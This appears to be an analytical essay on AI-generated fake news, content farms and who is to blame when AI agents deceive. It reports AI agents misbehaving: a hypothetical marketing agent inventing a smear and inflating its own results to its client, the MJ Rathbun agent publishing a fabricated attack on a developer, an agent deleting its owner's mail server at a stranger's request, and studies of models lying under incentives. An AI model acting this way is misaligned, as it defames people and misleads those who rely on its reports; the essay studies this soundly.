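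NewsGuard tied 358 of the sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose websites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Vinci writes that the French government has linked the operation to Russian military intelligence. Most of the other farms appear to be run for advertising money, so they publish whatever brings visitors instead of promoting a particular message.

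In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship if the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola isn't a Super Bowl sponsor. Ads from Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and other companies ran on the site, so these companies were helping to fund false news, probably without knowing it. NewsGuard found ads from 141 well-known brands on such sites over two months. In 2023 it said the automated process for placing ads was so opaque that brands "likely have no idea", according to Gizmodo's *Content Farms Are Using AI Chatbots to Plagiarize News Outlets*.

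A site called CitizenWatchReport published the false claim that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media then spread the claim inside the United States, where readers would have seen a broadcaster citing an American website. Nothing in The Decoder's account suggests that Russia ordered the story, and it may not have needed to. When thousands of sites publish dozens of articles a day, a government can wait for a useful false story to appear and repeat it without commissioning one.

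An advertiser isn't a client like the ferry owner, because it sets no aim and gets only the ad it paid for. But it can stop paying, and NewsGuard licenses its list to brands and agencies so that they can avoid these sites. Google's advertising service often profits from the farms, while Google News and Google Discover send them readers. In 2023 Google told Bloomberg that it judges content by its quality, not by how it was made (*AI chatbots have been used to create dozens of news content farms*, carried by the Irish Independent). It removed ads from some of the sites after Bloomberg asked about them.

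### What a follower count is worth

Followers are the easiest result for an operator to show a client. Meta publishes the ad spending and follower counts of some networks it removes, which allows a rough comparison. The table adds the followers of Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts together, so it counts some people twice.

| Network | Spent on ads | Followers | Ad spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
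| Israeli influence-for-hire | $100 | 280,500 | less than 0.1 cents |
| Russian, aimed at Hungary | $1,400 | 15,200 | 9 cents |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | $21,400 | 189,600 | 11 cents |
| Russian, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | $27,600 | 64,600 | 43 cents |
| Russian, International Burke Institute | $6,400 | 400 | $16 |

These figures leave out salaries, software and accounts, which probably cost more than the ads. Still, they show that ad spending is a poor predictor of audience size. The Burke Institute spent 64 times as much on ads as the Israeli network but gained only about one follower for every 700 the network gained.

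Meta doesn't say how many of the Israeli network's followers were real people, so the figure may not show that automated comments worked. The network's own 1,259 accounts and profiles could make up less than half a percent of the followers, but operators can buy the rest. Every year since 2019, the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has bought fake engagement for harmless posts to see whether platforms remove it. In its sixth test, two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it found that such services were still widely available.

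Clients also depend on operators to report results, and operators exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the people behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranian operators reported their social media results using what OpenAI called "a deceptive calculation". Their comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

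The client can be deceived too. A ferry owner who hires a marketing firm, for example, sees a weekly chart that the firm prepares, and the firm wants its contract renewed. If the firm's AI agent prepares the chart and its instructions reward it for follower numbers, it has a reason to inflate them. This might help explain why somebody keeps funding Doppelganger.

### Reach and belief

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spreads. The four operations below all come from OpenAI's 2026 reports.

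| Operation | Category | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts against American data centres | 1 | Little or no engagement for most posts on X |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Low views per post, 10,000 to 20,000 followers on each Telegram channel |
| Iranian articles under invented bylines | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark | 5 | Public comments by politicians |

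The two operations that did best placed their material in real news outlets. OpenAI also found in its October cases that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than networks of fake accounts did. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, called the Russian method "narrative laundering". Operators therefore have a reason to use agents to write to editors rather than to post thousands of comments.

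Even a 5 on this scale doesn't show how many people believed a story. The Polish politician was on the far right, and OpenAI said the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions", so the politician may already have held the view and used the story as an occasion to express it. The Bolivian denial shows that officials had heard the rumour about the water supply and worried that others would believe it. The denial may also have spread the rumour to people who hadn't heard it. Residents could fill buckets as a precaution without quite believing that the water would stop, and that would satisfy a client who wanted alarm during the protests.

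The Chinese campaign about data centres consisted of comments and images on X that few people responded to. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that the campaign was rated Category One, the least effective, and OpenAI said it mattered for reasons other than any apparent shift in public opinion. Vinci writes of the campaign, "It works", and cites a study in *Nature* that found conversations with AI about four times as persuasive as traditional political ads, but that study concerned conversations rather than social media posts.

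The same caution applies to sites that aim at chatbots. Vinci, who calls the Pravda network Portal Kombat, cites NewsGuard's estimate that it published 3.6 million stories in 2024. NewsGuard's tests found that chatbots regularly passed on its propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a later joint project with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false narrative as true or left a false premise unchallenged. A page of search results failed only if all its relevant links offered false information. Because that standard is lenient, the chatbots' lead is fairly convincing. The chatbots did cite state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them. But a chatbot can cite a site without repeating its claims, so a client who counts citations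 would overestimate what it had bought.

A page's follower count can greatly overstate how many people a story persuades. Suppose 20,000 of the ferry page's 100,000 followers are fake. A story reaches one in ten of the real ones, or 8,000 people, and half of those read past the headline. Of these 4,000 readers, 3,000 already thought the rival was unreliable. That leaves 1,000 people whose minds the story could change, and a single article would probably change only some of them.

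The owner might not mind that the page persuaded almost nobody. A small board decides on the licence, and it helps the owner if one member reads the story about the ignored fire alarm and asks the rival to explain it at the hearing.

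## Can the agent itself be to blame?

An AI agent can probably deceive people, but today's agents don't seem to deserve blame for it. To deceive, an agent needs a goal and some idea of what its audience will believe. To deserve blame, it would also have to understand why the deception was wrong and be able to answer for it. There is no good evidence that any fake-news agent can do either.

### Four conditions of blame

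People sometimes use "blame" just to name a cause. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, point out that someone can blame a traffic jam for making them late without thinking the jam did anything wrong. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates causing an outcome, being responsible for it and deserving criticism for it. For example, a ferry captain who cancels a sailing because of a storm is responsible for stranding the passengers but isn't to blame, because the storm justifies the decision.

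The ferry agent certainly caused the story about the ignored fire alarm. For it to deserve criticism too, it would normally have to meet four conditions:

1. Intention: it meant to do what it did.
2. Knowledge: it knew that the story was false and could hurt somebody.
3. Control: it could have done something else, and nobody forced it.
4. Ability to answer: it can understand the criticism, give its reasons, and make amends or accept a penalty.

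The agent meets the intention condition fairly well. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports that most scholars think intentional action requires a desire for the result and a belief, or knowledge, that one is bringing it about. In a program, a stored goal and a plan can play these two roles. The ferry agent had the goal of damaging the rival and planned the interview to reach it. If its only goal had been to reach a follower target, it would still have meant to publish the interview, but the damage to the rival would have been a side effect.

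Researchers can partly test what an agent knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model's answer as its belief if the model has no reason to mislead and answers related questions consistently. An investigator could copy the ferry agent and its notes, remove its two goals from the copy, and ask the copy whether the ship's engineer exists. If the copy says no however the investigator words the question, the agent knew in this limited sense that the interview was fake.

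*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses a similar idea to separate lies from hallucinations. Suppose a model names the island's harbour correctly 95 times in 100 when told to be truthful, but only 10 times in 100 when it has a reason to mislead. The 5% of answers it gets wrong when told to be truthful are hallucinations, and its lying rate is 1 − 0.10, or 90%. The gap shows that the model usually had the right answer available and gave a wrong one anyway.

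Such tests won't always give a clear answer, because Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models sometimes judged their own fabrications to be true. Blame also requires more than knowing that a story is false. The prosecutor models sometimes seemed to know that they were breaking a rule, but a program can store a rule without understanding what it protects. Stuart and Kneer cite the philosopher Neil Levy's view that someone who has a moral code but doesn't fully understand what it means to cause another person harm or distress is not a full moral agent. On that view, the ferry agent would know that the engineer is invented but not understand why inventing him is wrong.

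Control is harder to judge. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the program usually draws one at random. Suppose that in 100 runs from the same starting point, the ferry agent invents the engineer 30 times and reports a real breakdown 70 times. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation isn't choice. That seems right, since a die also lands differently each time. But the agent could still have control, which depends more on whether it would act differently if it had different reasons. For instance, it might invent the engineer only 5 times in 100 after learning that fact-checkers were watching the page.

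This would show that the agent responds to the risk of losing followers, which is a reason of a sort. That isn't enough for sceptics, who argue, according to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), that current systems can act in accordance with reasons but not for them. An agent that drops the engineer to protect its follower count has complied with the rule against lying, but not because of the rule.

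The agent does worst on the ability to answer. Stuart and Kneer describe several accounts of blame. It might be a judgment that the person deserves a poor "moral grade" or has shown ill will, a feeling such as resentment, or an attempt to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. We can grade the ferry agent's conduct, but there is no evidence that it bears the rival any ill will. It could write a moving apology in seconds, but nobody would have grounds to think it felt sorry.

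Punishing the agent is no easier. The firm could delete the page, but the same model may be writing software for thousands of other customers, and the firm could give the agent's notes and instructions to a different model the next day. It isn't clear whether the wrongdoer would be the model, the notes or the combination of the two that ran last spring. People also change over time, but they can't avoid a penalty by passing their memories to a replacement.

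### The case that a program can deceive

More than 25 years ago, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* that programs would deceive on purpose, often for good reasons. A database might have to give an intruder a false cover story to protect a secret, and a buyer wouldn't want a bidding agent to reveal how much it was willing to pay. The abstract of the published article, *Artificial liars* (2000), also lists war, commerce and fraud among the malicious uses.

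*Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) summarises Castelfranchi's three kinds of deception by agents. A person can deceive others through an agent, the agent can deceive others by itself, or it can deceive the person it works for. In the ferry operation, the owner could dictate a false story for the agent to post, the agent could invent an engineer nobody asked for, and it could inflate the weekly chart the owner sees. The owner is plainly the liar in the first case, so the agent's own blame is mainly an issue in the other two.

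Functionalism is the main philosophical support for saying that the agent itself deceives. It defines a belief by what it does in a system, such as responding to evidence and guiding action towards a goal, rather than by what the system is made of, just as a clock can keep time with springs or quartz. *AI Deception* uses this view to argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals without a humanlike nervous system. If so, a goal and a model of the target's beliefs are enough for deception. Sarkadi's Donald program has both. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to have something similar, since it could usually arrange a simulated building so that the occupants formed the intended beliefs.

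Dung and Thormann (2026) call those who explain the abilities of language models by mental states "inflationists". Some inflationists attribute only mental representations to current models, while others attribute full intentional agency or even consciousness. The argument that these models can deceive requires only the weaker claims.

### Borrowed goals and missing understanding

One objection to blaming the agent is that its goals belong to somebody else. Keshet calls a language model's apparent purposes derived, roughly as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who put it up. Sarkadi wrote in the 2020 handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues that the AI behind fake news and deepfakes was merely a tool for humans who intended to be dishonest. Part of Sarkadi's reason was that such systems couldn't work out what information to give to whom. That was a fair description in 2020, but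 newer models can do this in at least some settings, as when o3 chose which facts to disclose and which to withhold.

Taking a goal from someone else doesn't seem to rule out deception, though. A press officer who buries a scandal because the boss wants it buried still deceives the public. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) treats a model's instructions as its goals, and counts misleading output as deceptive if it helps carry out those instructions and contradicts information available to the model. By this definition, inventing the engineer was deceptive because it helped carry out the order to damage the rival.

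The objection works better against blame. The press officer could have decided that the boss's aim was wrong and resigned, so by staying they made it partly their own. Some models refuse harmful requests, but their developers trained them to, and it is disputed whether such a refusal expresses the model's own commitment. Keshet argues that it can't, because the model's outputs aren't commitments that it owns.

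Other critics say that a program understands too little to lie. Castro (2020) argues in *Lying, computers and self-awareness* that ordinary computers can't lie, and that moral agency requires self-awareness, not just behaviour that looks self-aware. Castro acknowledges that only a sentient system itself might be able to recognise its sentience. If so, no outside test would settle whether the ferry agent could be to blame.

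Many philosophers instead describe what language models produce as "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that a liar has to care about the truth enough to deceive someone about it. The description fits a chatbot that fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, but it fits the ferry agent less well. The agent may be indifferent to whether the rival's boats are dangerous, but the interview damages the rival only if readers think the engineer is real.

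### Deceiving without being to blame

A three-year-old who hides a broken cup and says the cat broke it has a goal and some idea of what a parent will believe. Most parents would say the child lied, but few would hold the child fully to blame, because small children don't yet understand much about why lying is wrong. An AI agent could likewise lie without being fully to blame. Functionalist arguments support the claim that it has a goal and a model of its readers, while the arguments against blame concern its moral understanding and its ability to answer for what it does, so both can be correct.

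The comparison with children is limited, because parents scold children partly to teach them, and children grow up. An operator can correct an agent by retraining it, but that is closer to repair than to blame, and the correction may be lost if the operator switches to another model.

Philosophers who think AI could eventually be blameworthy tend to look for capacities such as rationality and normative judgment (weighing what one ought to do). *Asymmetric Communication* contrasts them with those who think consciousness is also necessary. If such capacities are enough, an agent would become a better candidate for blame if it kept the same identity for years, could refuse an order because of the person it would hurt, and had something of its own to lose. If consciousness is necessary, these changes would not be enough. Neither view gives much reason to blame the ferry agent.

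Denying that the agent deceives, however, does little for the people who read its stories. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a person who believes a robot cares about them is deceived even if nobody intended it. People who read about the fire alarm have a false belief whether or not the agent counts as deceiving them, and the rival may lose its licence because of that belief.

### What people say when asked

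Ordinary people are more willing than most philosophers to say that a machine lied. In Kneer's experiment, 333 Americans read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who knows that the manager doesn't want to be disturbed and tells a guest that she is out. Some participants read that Ken was a person, and others that he was a robot that made its own decisions. When the manager was in the hotel, 92% of each group said that Ken lied. When she had unexpectedly gone out, so that Ken's statement happened to be true, 75% said that the human lied and 64% said that the robot did, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally.

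However, in Kneer's story, Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office. The story therefore assumes that Ken has beliefs, while philosophers dispute whether real systems do. The result shows that people will call a machine a liar if they accept that it has beliefs, but not whether they would accept that the ferry agent has them.

Stuart and Kneer had 513 Americans each read one of 12 versions of a story in which a potato farmer used a new fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The farmer was a human, a company or a robot. Whether the story said the farmer knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants could say that the robot only "knew" in scare quotes, but they didn't prefer that to saying that it really knew.

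The company received about as much blame as the human. When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than either. It also received less than it did when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest people may sense that blaming a robot for real harm would let the responsible humans off. That is possible, but only about 43 people read each version. The drop in the robot's blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

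A much larger survey found a clearer difference between people and machines. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 Americans stories in which an AI program, a robot or a person caused harm in medicine or war. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

| | AI programs and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
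| How much punishment? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware of the act? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants thought the machines were hardly aware of what they did, yet many still wanted to punish them. They also tended to think that punishment wouldn't deter a machine or give it what it deserved, and they opposed letting machines own property, without which a machine couldn't pay a fine. They probably didn't just mean "correct" by "punish". Participants tended to think that machines could learn from their mistakes, but those who thought so most strongly didn't want more punishment than the others.

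People in these surveys rated each party separately, so they could blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. Zhan and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users who had received misleading answers gives a better idea of how people divide responsibility. In that survey, 50% held the designers or creators responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% users. But the most common complaint was that answers were too simple, and people might judge a deliberate smear differently.

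Sarkadi, Mei and Awad studied deception on somebody's behalf. They asked 424 Americans to judge a human or AI secretary, marketing expert, lawyer and two spokespersons, who all misled people at work. The AI marketing expert did so without saying anything false, by designing offers around many people's belief that a quarter is more than a third, much as the ferry agent used a true story about cancellations. Participants found deception by an AI about as acceptable as deception by a human. Whether the deceiver was working for the participants, against them or between strangers also made no clear difference.

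But the person who benefited received about half a point less responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the deceiver was an AI. The paper's discussion also describes participants as giving the AI deceiver less responsibility than the human one, although that difference was small enough to be chance. Half a point isn't much, but the ferry owner, who benefits from the ferry agent's work, would welcome even a small reduction in responsibility.

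Kneer cites a related finding from *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) that people who used robots to do wrong received less blame than they deserved. Kneer warns that the same could happen with political smear campaigns. The public's willingness to blame machines therefore matters even if it is mistaken, because a jury or an electorate might make the same mistake.

### Should the law treat an agent as a person?

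A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold its own rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so someone can sue a company for damages even if no single employee meant any harm. Since a company doesn't need a mind to be a legal person, the law could in principle make an agent one without deciding whether it deserves blame.

The idea of giving AI legal personhood drew wide attention after a 2017 European Parliament committee report proposed a legal status for autonomous robots, so that they could pay for damage they cause. AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the proposal. Lima and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides. Supporters say that personhood could help victims get compensation and would fill the responsibility gap. Opponents reply that a machine can't suffer punishment and has no money to pay victims.

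Older law gives some support to the idea that an agent itself can be to blame. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical assistant that has adapted to its owner for years. It overhears the owner complaining about a coworker and, without being asked, posts vicious lies about the coworker online. It may be impossible to tell whether the assistant's design or its experience with the owner caused this. The essay suggests that the law could treat such an agent like a company or a dangerous animal, and perhaps require insurance before it may speak in public, but doesn't claim that this would clearly be a good idea.

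The most serious objection is that personhood for machines would shield people from responsibility. Suppose the false interview costs the ferry owner's rival €2 million. The marketing firm has registered its agent as a legal person, and the agent has €10,000 in its own account. If the agent alone is liable, the rival recovers 0.5% of its loss, and the firm can register another agent the next day. Pope Leo XIV also warned, in October 2026, that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility.

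The law could stop personhood from shielding the firm and the owner by keeping them liable alongside the agent, or by requiring the agent to hold enough money or insurance. Those measures would help the rival, but it is hard to see what personhood adds. Many places require drivers to insure their cars without treating cars as legal persons, and a law could make operators insure their agents in the same way. Personhood and compulsory insurance would both work best with operators who use their own names. A firm that hides behind a fake newspaper is unlikely to insure the agent that writes it, or to register that agent as a person.

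## Why is it hard to blame the people behind it?

The people behind an agent are hard to blame because they may not have chosen or foreseen the story it published, and several people may each have done only part of the work. Neither reason excuses someone who launched an agent knowing it might invent things and then didn't check what it wrote. A client who gave only a vague goal is harder to judge, since an honest client might have given the same order.

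### Machines that nobody fully controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they control. A person has control only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between different actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

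This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after people start to use it. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to office traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The lift will also make some mistakes however well it's built, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias adds that software agents operate out of their creator's sight, so the creator may hear about a fault only much later. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept some harms for which it can't justly blame anyone.

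The ferry agent resembles the lift because it learned from share counts after the marketing firm launched it, and nobody at the firm could have predicted an interview about a fire alarm. But the owner wanted the agent to damage the rival, while nobody wanted the lift to delay the executive.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to Sparrow to blame its designers, the officer who ordered its use or the machine itself. In a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow accepts that we could insist on blaming the officer, but we would then sometimes hold officers entirely responsible for acts they couldn't control. Sparrow also thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for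 the deaths it causes, and so concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow's argument assumes a very independent machine. He thinks a fully autonomous agent acts on goals that it has in some sense chosen, and other people escape blame only to the extent that the goals were the agent's own. The owner and the firm gave the ferry agent its goals, so the argument doesn't excuse the owner, though Sparrow may be right about the aircraft.

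### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways in which computers make it harder to hold anyone to account. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, returned to them in the light of machine learning. In the ferry case they might look like this:

- Many hands: the owner ordered the campaign, a manager set the goals, a technician connected the agent to the page and a developer trained the model, so no one person produced the interview.
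- Bugs: the firm calls the invented engineer a software error and says that such errors are unavoidable.
- The computer as scapegoat: the firm says that the AI wrote the story, as though the AI could take the blame.
- Ownership without liability: the developer owns the model and earns money from it, but accepts no liability for what it writes.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that companies and bureaucracies created the problem of many hands long before AI. The problem is that when many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. AI makes this worse by involving more people and making the result harder to predict. A crash in a partly automated car can involve the driver, the car maker, separate software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set the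 standards and license the drivers.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents with real email accounts, and one agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. The paper lists five candidates for blame without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the programmers whose software gave the agent such broad powers, and the company that trained a model that could be persuaded to do this.

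Involving more people doesn't automatically make any of them less to blame. If the manager and the technician both know the engineer is invented, and either could delete the interview, each is fully to blame for leaving it up. Blame is harder to assign when each person knows only some of the facts. Suppose the manager knows the agent has orders to damage the rival, but believes someone reads every article before it is published. The technician knows nobody reads them, but doesn't know about the orders. Neither knows enough to expect a smear. Whoever runs the firm could still be to blame for not making it anyone's job to know both facts.

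An agent can also remove the human writer from the chain. When a person makes up a story, at least the writer knows it is false, and the writer is normally the easiest person to blame, but the ferry firm had no human writer.

### Blame for launching the agent

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps, with different causes. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the responsibility gap as a new problem that nobody can solve. The ferry examples in the table are hypothetical.

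| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who meets the conditions for blame | Nobody at the firm chose or foresaw the invented engineer |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened and why | The manager can't say why the agent chose a fire alarm |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The licensing board used an AI summary of local news and can't say how the interview affected its decision |
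| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and willing to | Nobody at the firm thought that checking articles was their job |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the firm compensated the rival, for instance, it still might not be able to explain the interview or prevent the next one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system can be to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander decided to use the system, even without controlling which target it chose. They say the same of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, who have less power over such decisions.

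The marketing firm could reply that it had no idea the agent would invent an engineer. But it didn't need to know which story would be false. Suppose each article has a 1% chance of containing a damaging invention. The chance of at least one in 100 articles is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and in 300 articles it is about 95%. A firm that plans to publish every day for a year should therefore expect at least one. The 1% is probably generous, given that most of the promotional emails from the AI Village agents contained falsehoods.

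Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because knowing how often a machine goes wrong doesn't guarantee that it won't go wrong this time. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. A driver who speeds past a school every morning can't know which child might step into the road, but we would still blame the driver for hitting one.

Other philosophers think the gap exists but isn't much of a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to a bridge that collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame when this happens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people still disagree about what reasonable precautions would be for AI, and that engineers who set their own standard might honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when the public would disagree. The ferry firm couldn't use this defence under any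 plausible standard, since it took no precautions.

Blaming people for the launch has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose two firms launch identical agents, and one agent invents an engineer while the other happens to find a real breakdown to report. Both firms took the same risk, so they are equally to blame for taking it, although only one has harmed anybody. Anyone who thinks the unlucky firm deserves more blame has to explain why, since neither firm controlled the difference.

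### Missing evidence and missing people

Sometimes a person is plainly to blame, but outsiders can't tell who it is or what they did. If the ferry firm's records showed that the manager had read the interview and approved it, there would be no responsibility gap, because the manager would have published a lie. Without those records, it could look as if nobody knew.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to reconstruct what went wrong. Better records would help, but they can't settle every case. Logs might show that the agent chose a false fire alarm because an earlier story about smoke had done well, but not that anybody could have foreseen that choice. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that making AI systems more explainable is neither enough to close responsibility gaps nor always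 necessary.

They propose, in part, settling responsibility in advance. They want organisations to design systems so that, for every important action, at least one person understands what the system can and can't do, knows their own moral role and is able to carry it out. They call this condition tracing. Schulzke answers Sparrow in a related way in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, by looking at how the military chain of command already distributes responsibility.

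Putting an employee's name on a form wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition. Suppose the ferry firm makes one employee responsible for approving 500 posts a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, the checks would take 25 hours a day. The employee would be officially responsible, but the manager who designed the job would deserve much of the blame. The firm could instead require approval only for stories about the rival. With ten of those a day, the checks would take half an hour, and an employee who approved the interview without asking for the engineer's name would have little excuse.

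### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Nobody is known to have ordered the attack, so the case is a good test of whether a responsibility gap exists when the goal is innocent.

The account below combines Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a follow-up post with the same title, and what the operator said.

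1. The operator set up the agent on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to tools, memory and a schedule. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work.
2. The agent offered a change to Matplotlib. Shambaugh refused it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and because he had set this task aside for beginners.
3. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, which included made-up facts.
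4. It later published an apology. The code, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours.
5. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator says the only reply was "you should act more professional".
6. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator apologised to Shambaugh in case the experiment had harmed him. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub is no longer active.

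Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, but Shambaugh still doesn't know the name of the person behind the agent.

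Outsiders can't be sure how the attack came about. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The speed of the research, the style of the writing and the later apology all suggest an agent acting by itself. But the operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole story, and the only public records show what the agent did on GitHub.

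These odds are Shambaugh's own judgment, and he was the target. But if they are roughly right, there is a 25% chance that a human wrote, ordered or approved the attack. If someone did, the only obstacle to blaming them is a lack of evidence.

The remaining 75% covers two possibilities, and Shambaugh thinks there is no sharp line between them. The agent's personality came from a plain-English file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The operator may have written most of the file. But the agent could also edit it, and the operator claims not to know when some of the most combative lines appeared.

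The table applies the four main theories to the case, assuming that the agent acted by itself. The theories are older than the case, so the entries are inferences from what the theorists wrote about other machines.

| Theory | Blame for the attack | Blame for the six days afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias (control) | Nobody, if the operator couldn't have predicted it | The operator, who knew about it and could have stopped the agent |
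| Sparrow (whose ends?) | The operator, unless the agent had really formed its own ends | The operator |
| Many hands | Shared by the operator, the model companies and the makers of OpenClaw | Mostly the operator |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (launching) | The operator, for running an unpredictable agent without checks | The operator |

They agree about the six days because a responsibility gap exists only when someone doesn't know about a problem or can't act on it. Once the agent reported the reaction to its post, the operator knew something had gone wrong and could have read the post and taken it down.

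The operator's best defence for the attack itself is that it was hard to foresee. The agent was meant to fix software, its file included an instruction not to be "an asshole", and Shambaugh describes the attack as the first of its kind. That makes the operator look careless rather than malicious. Anyone who runs a similar agent now would have a weaker defence, because the case is public.

However, the operator caused much of their own ignorance. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. Matthias's lift was unpredictable because of how it learned, but this operator could have read a 1,100-word post in about five minutes. The operator also deliberately created a problem of many hands by switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The companies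 may share some blame, because their models went along with the attack even though the operator made no elaborate attempt to get around their safeguards, but only the operator had the full picture.

### How a vague goal makes cheating easier

The MJ Rathbun operator seems not to have wanted an attack on anybody. Other people may want something dishonest and prefer not to say so. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) explains that people who delegate unethical work usually name the result they want and ignore how the delegate gets it. For instance, a marketer can set a sales target for an AI system and never learn that it deceives customers.

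Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. The table shows how many were completely honest. The figures were almost the same in a study of 597 people and in a second study of 801, who could choose whether to delegate.

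| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. Participants who cheated with rules had to tell the program to report a 2 as, say, a 6, while those using the dial never had to mention a false report. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but they found the same pattern when they compared the numbers that participants reported. Participants could also gain at most 25 cents, so the experiment is better evidence that vagueness makes cheating easier than of how many business owners would cheat.

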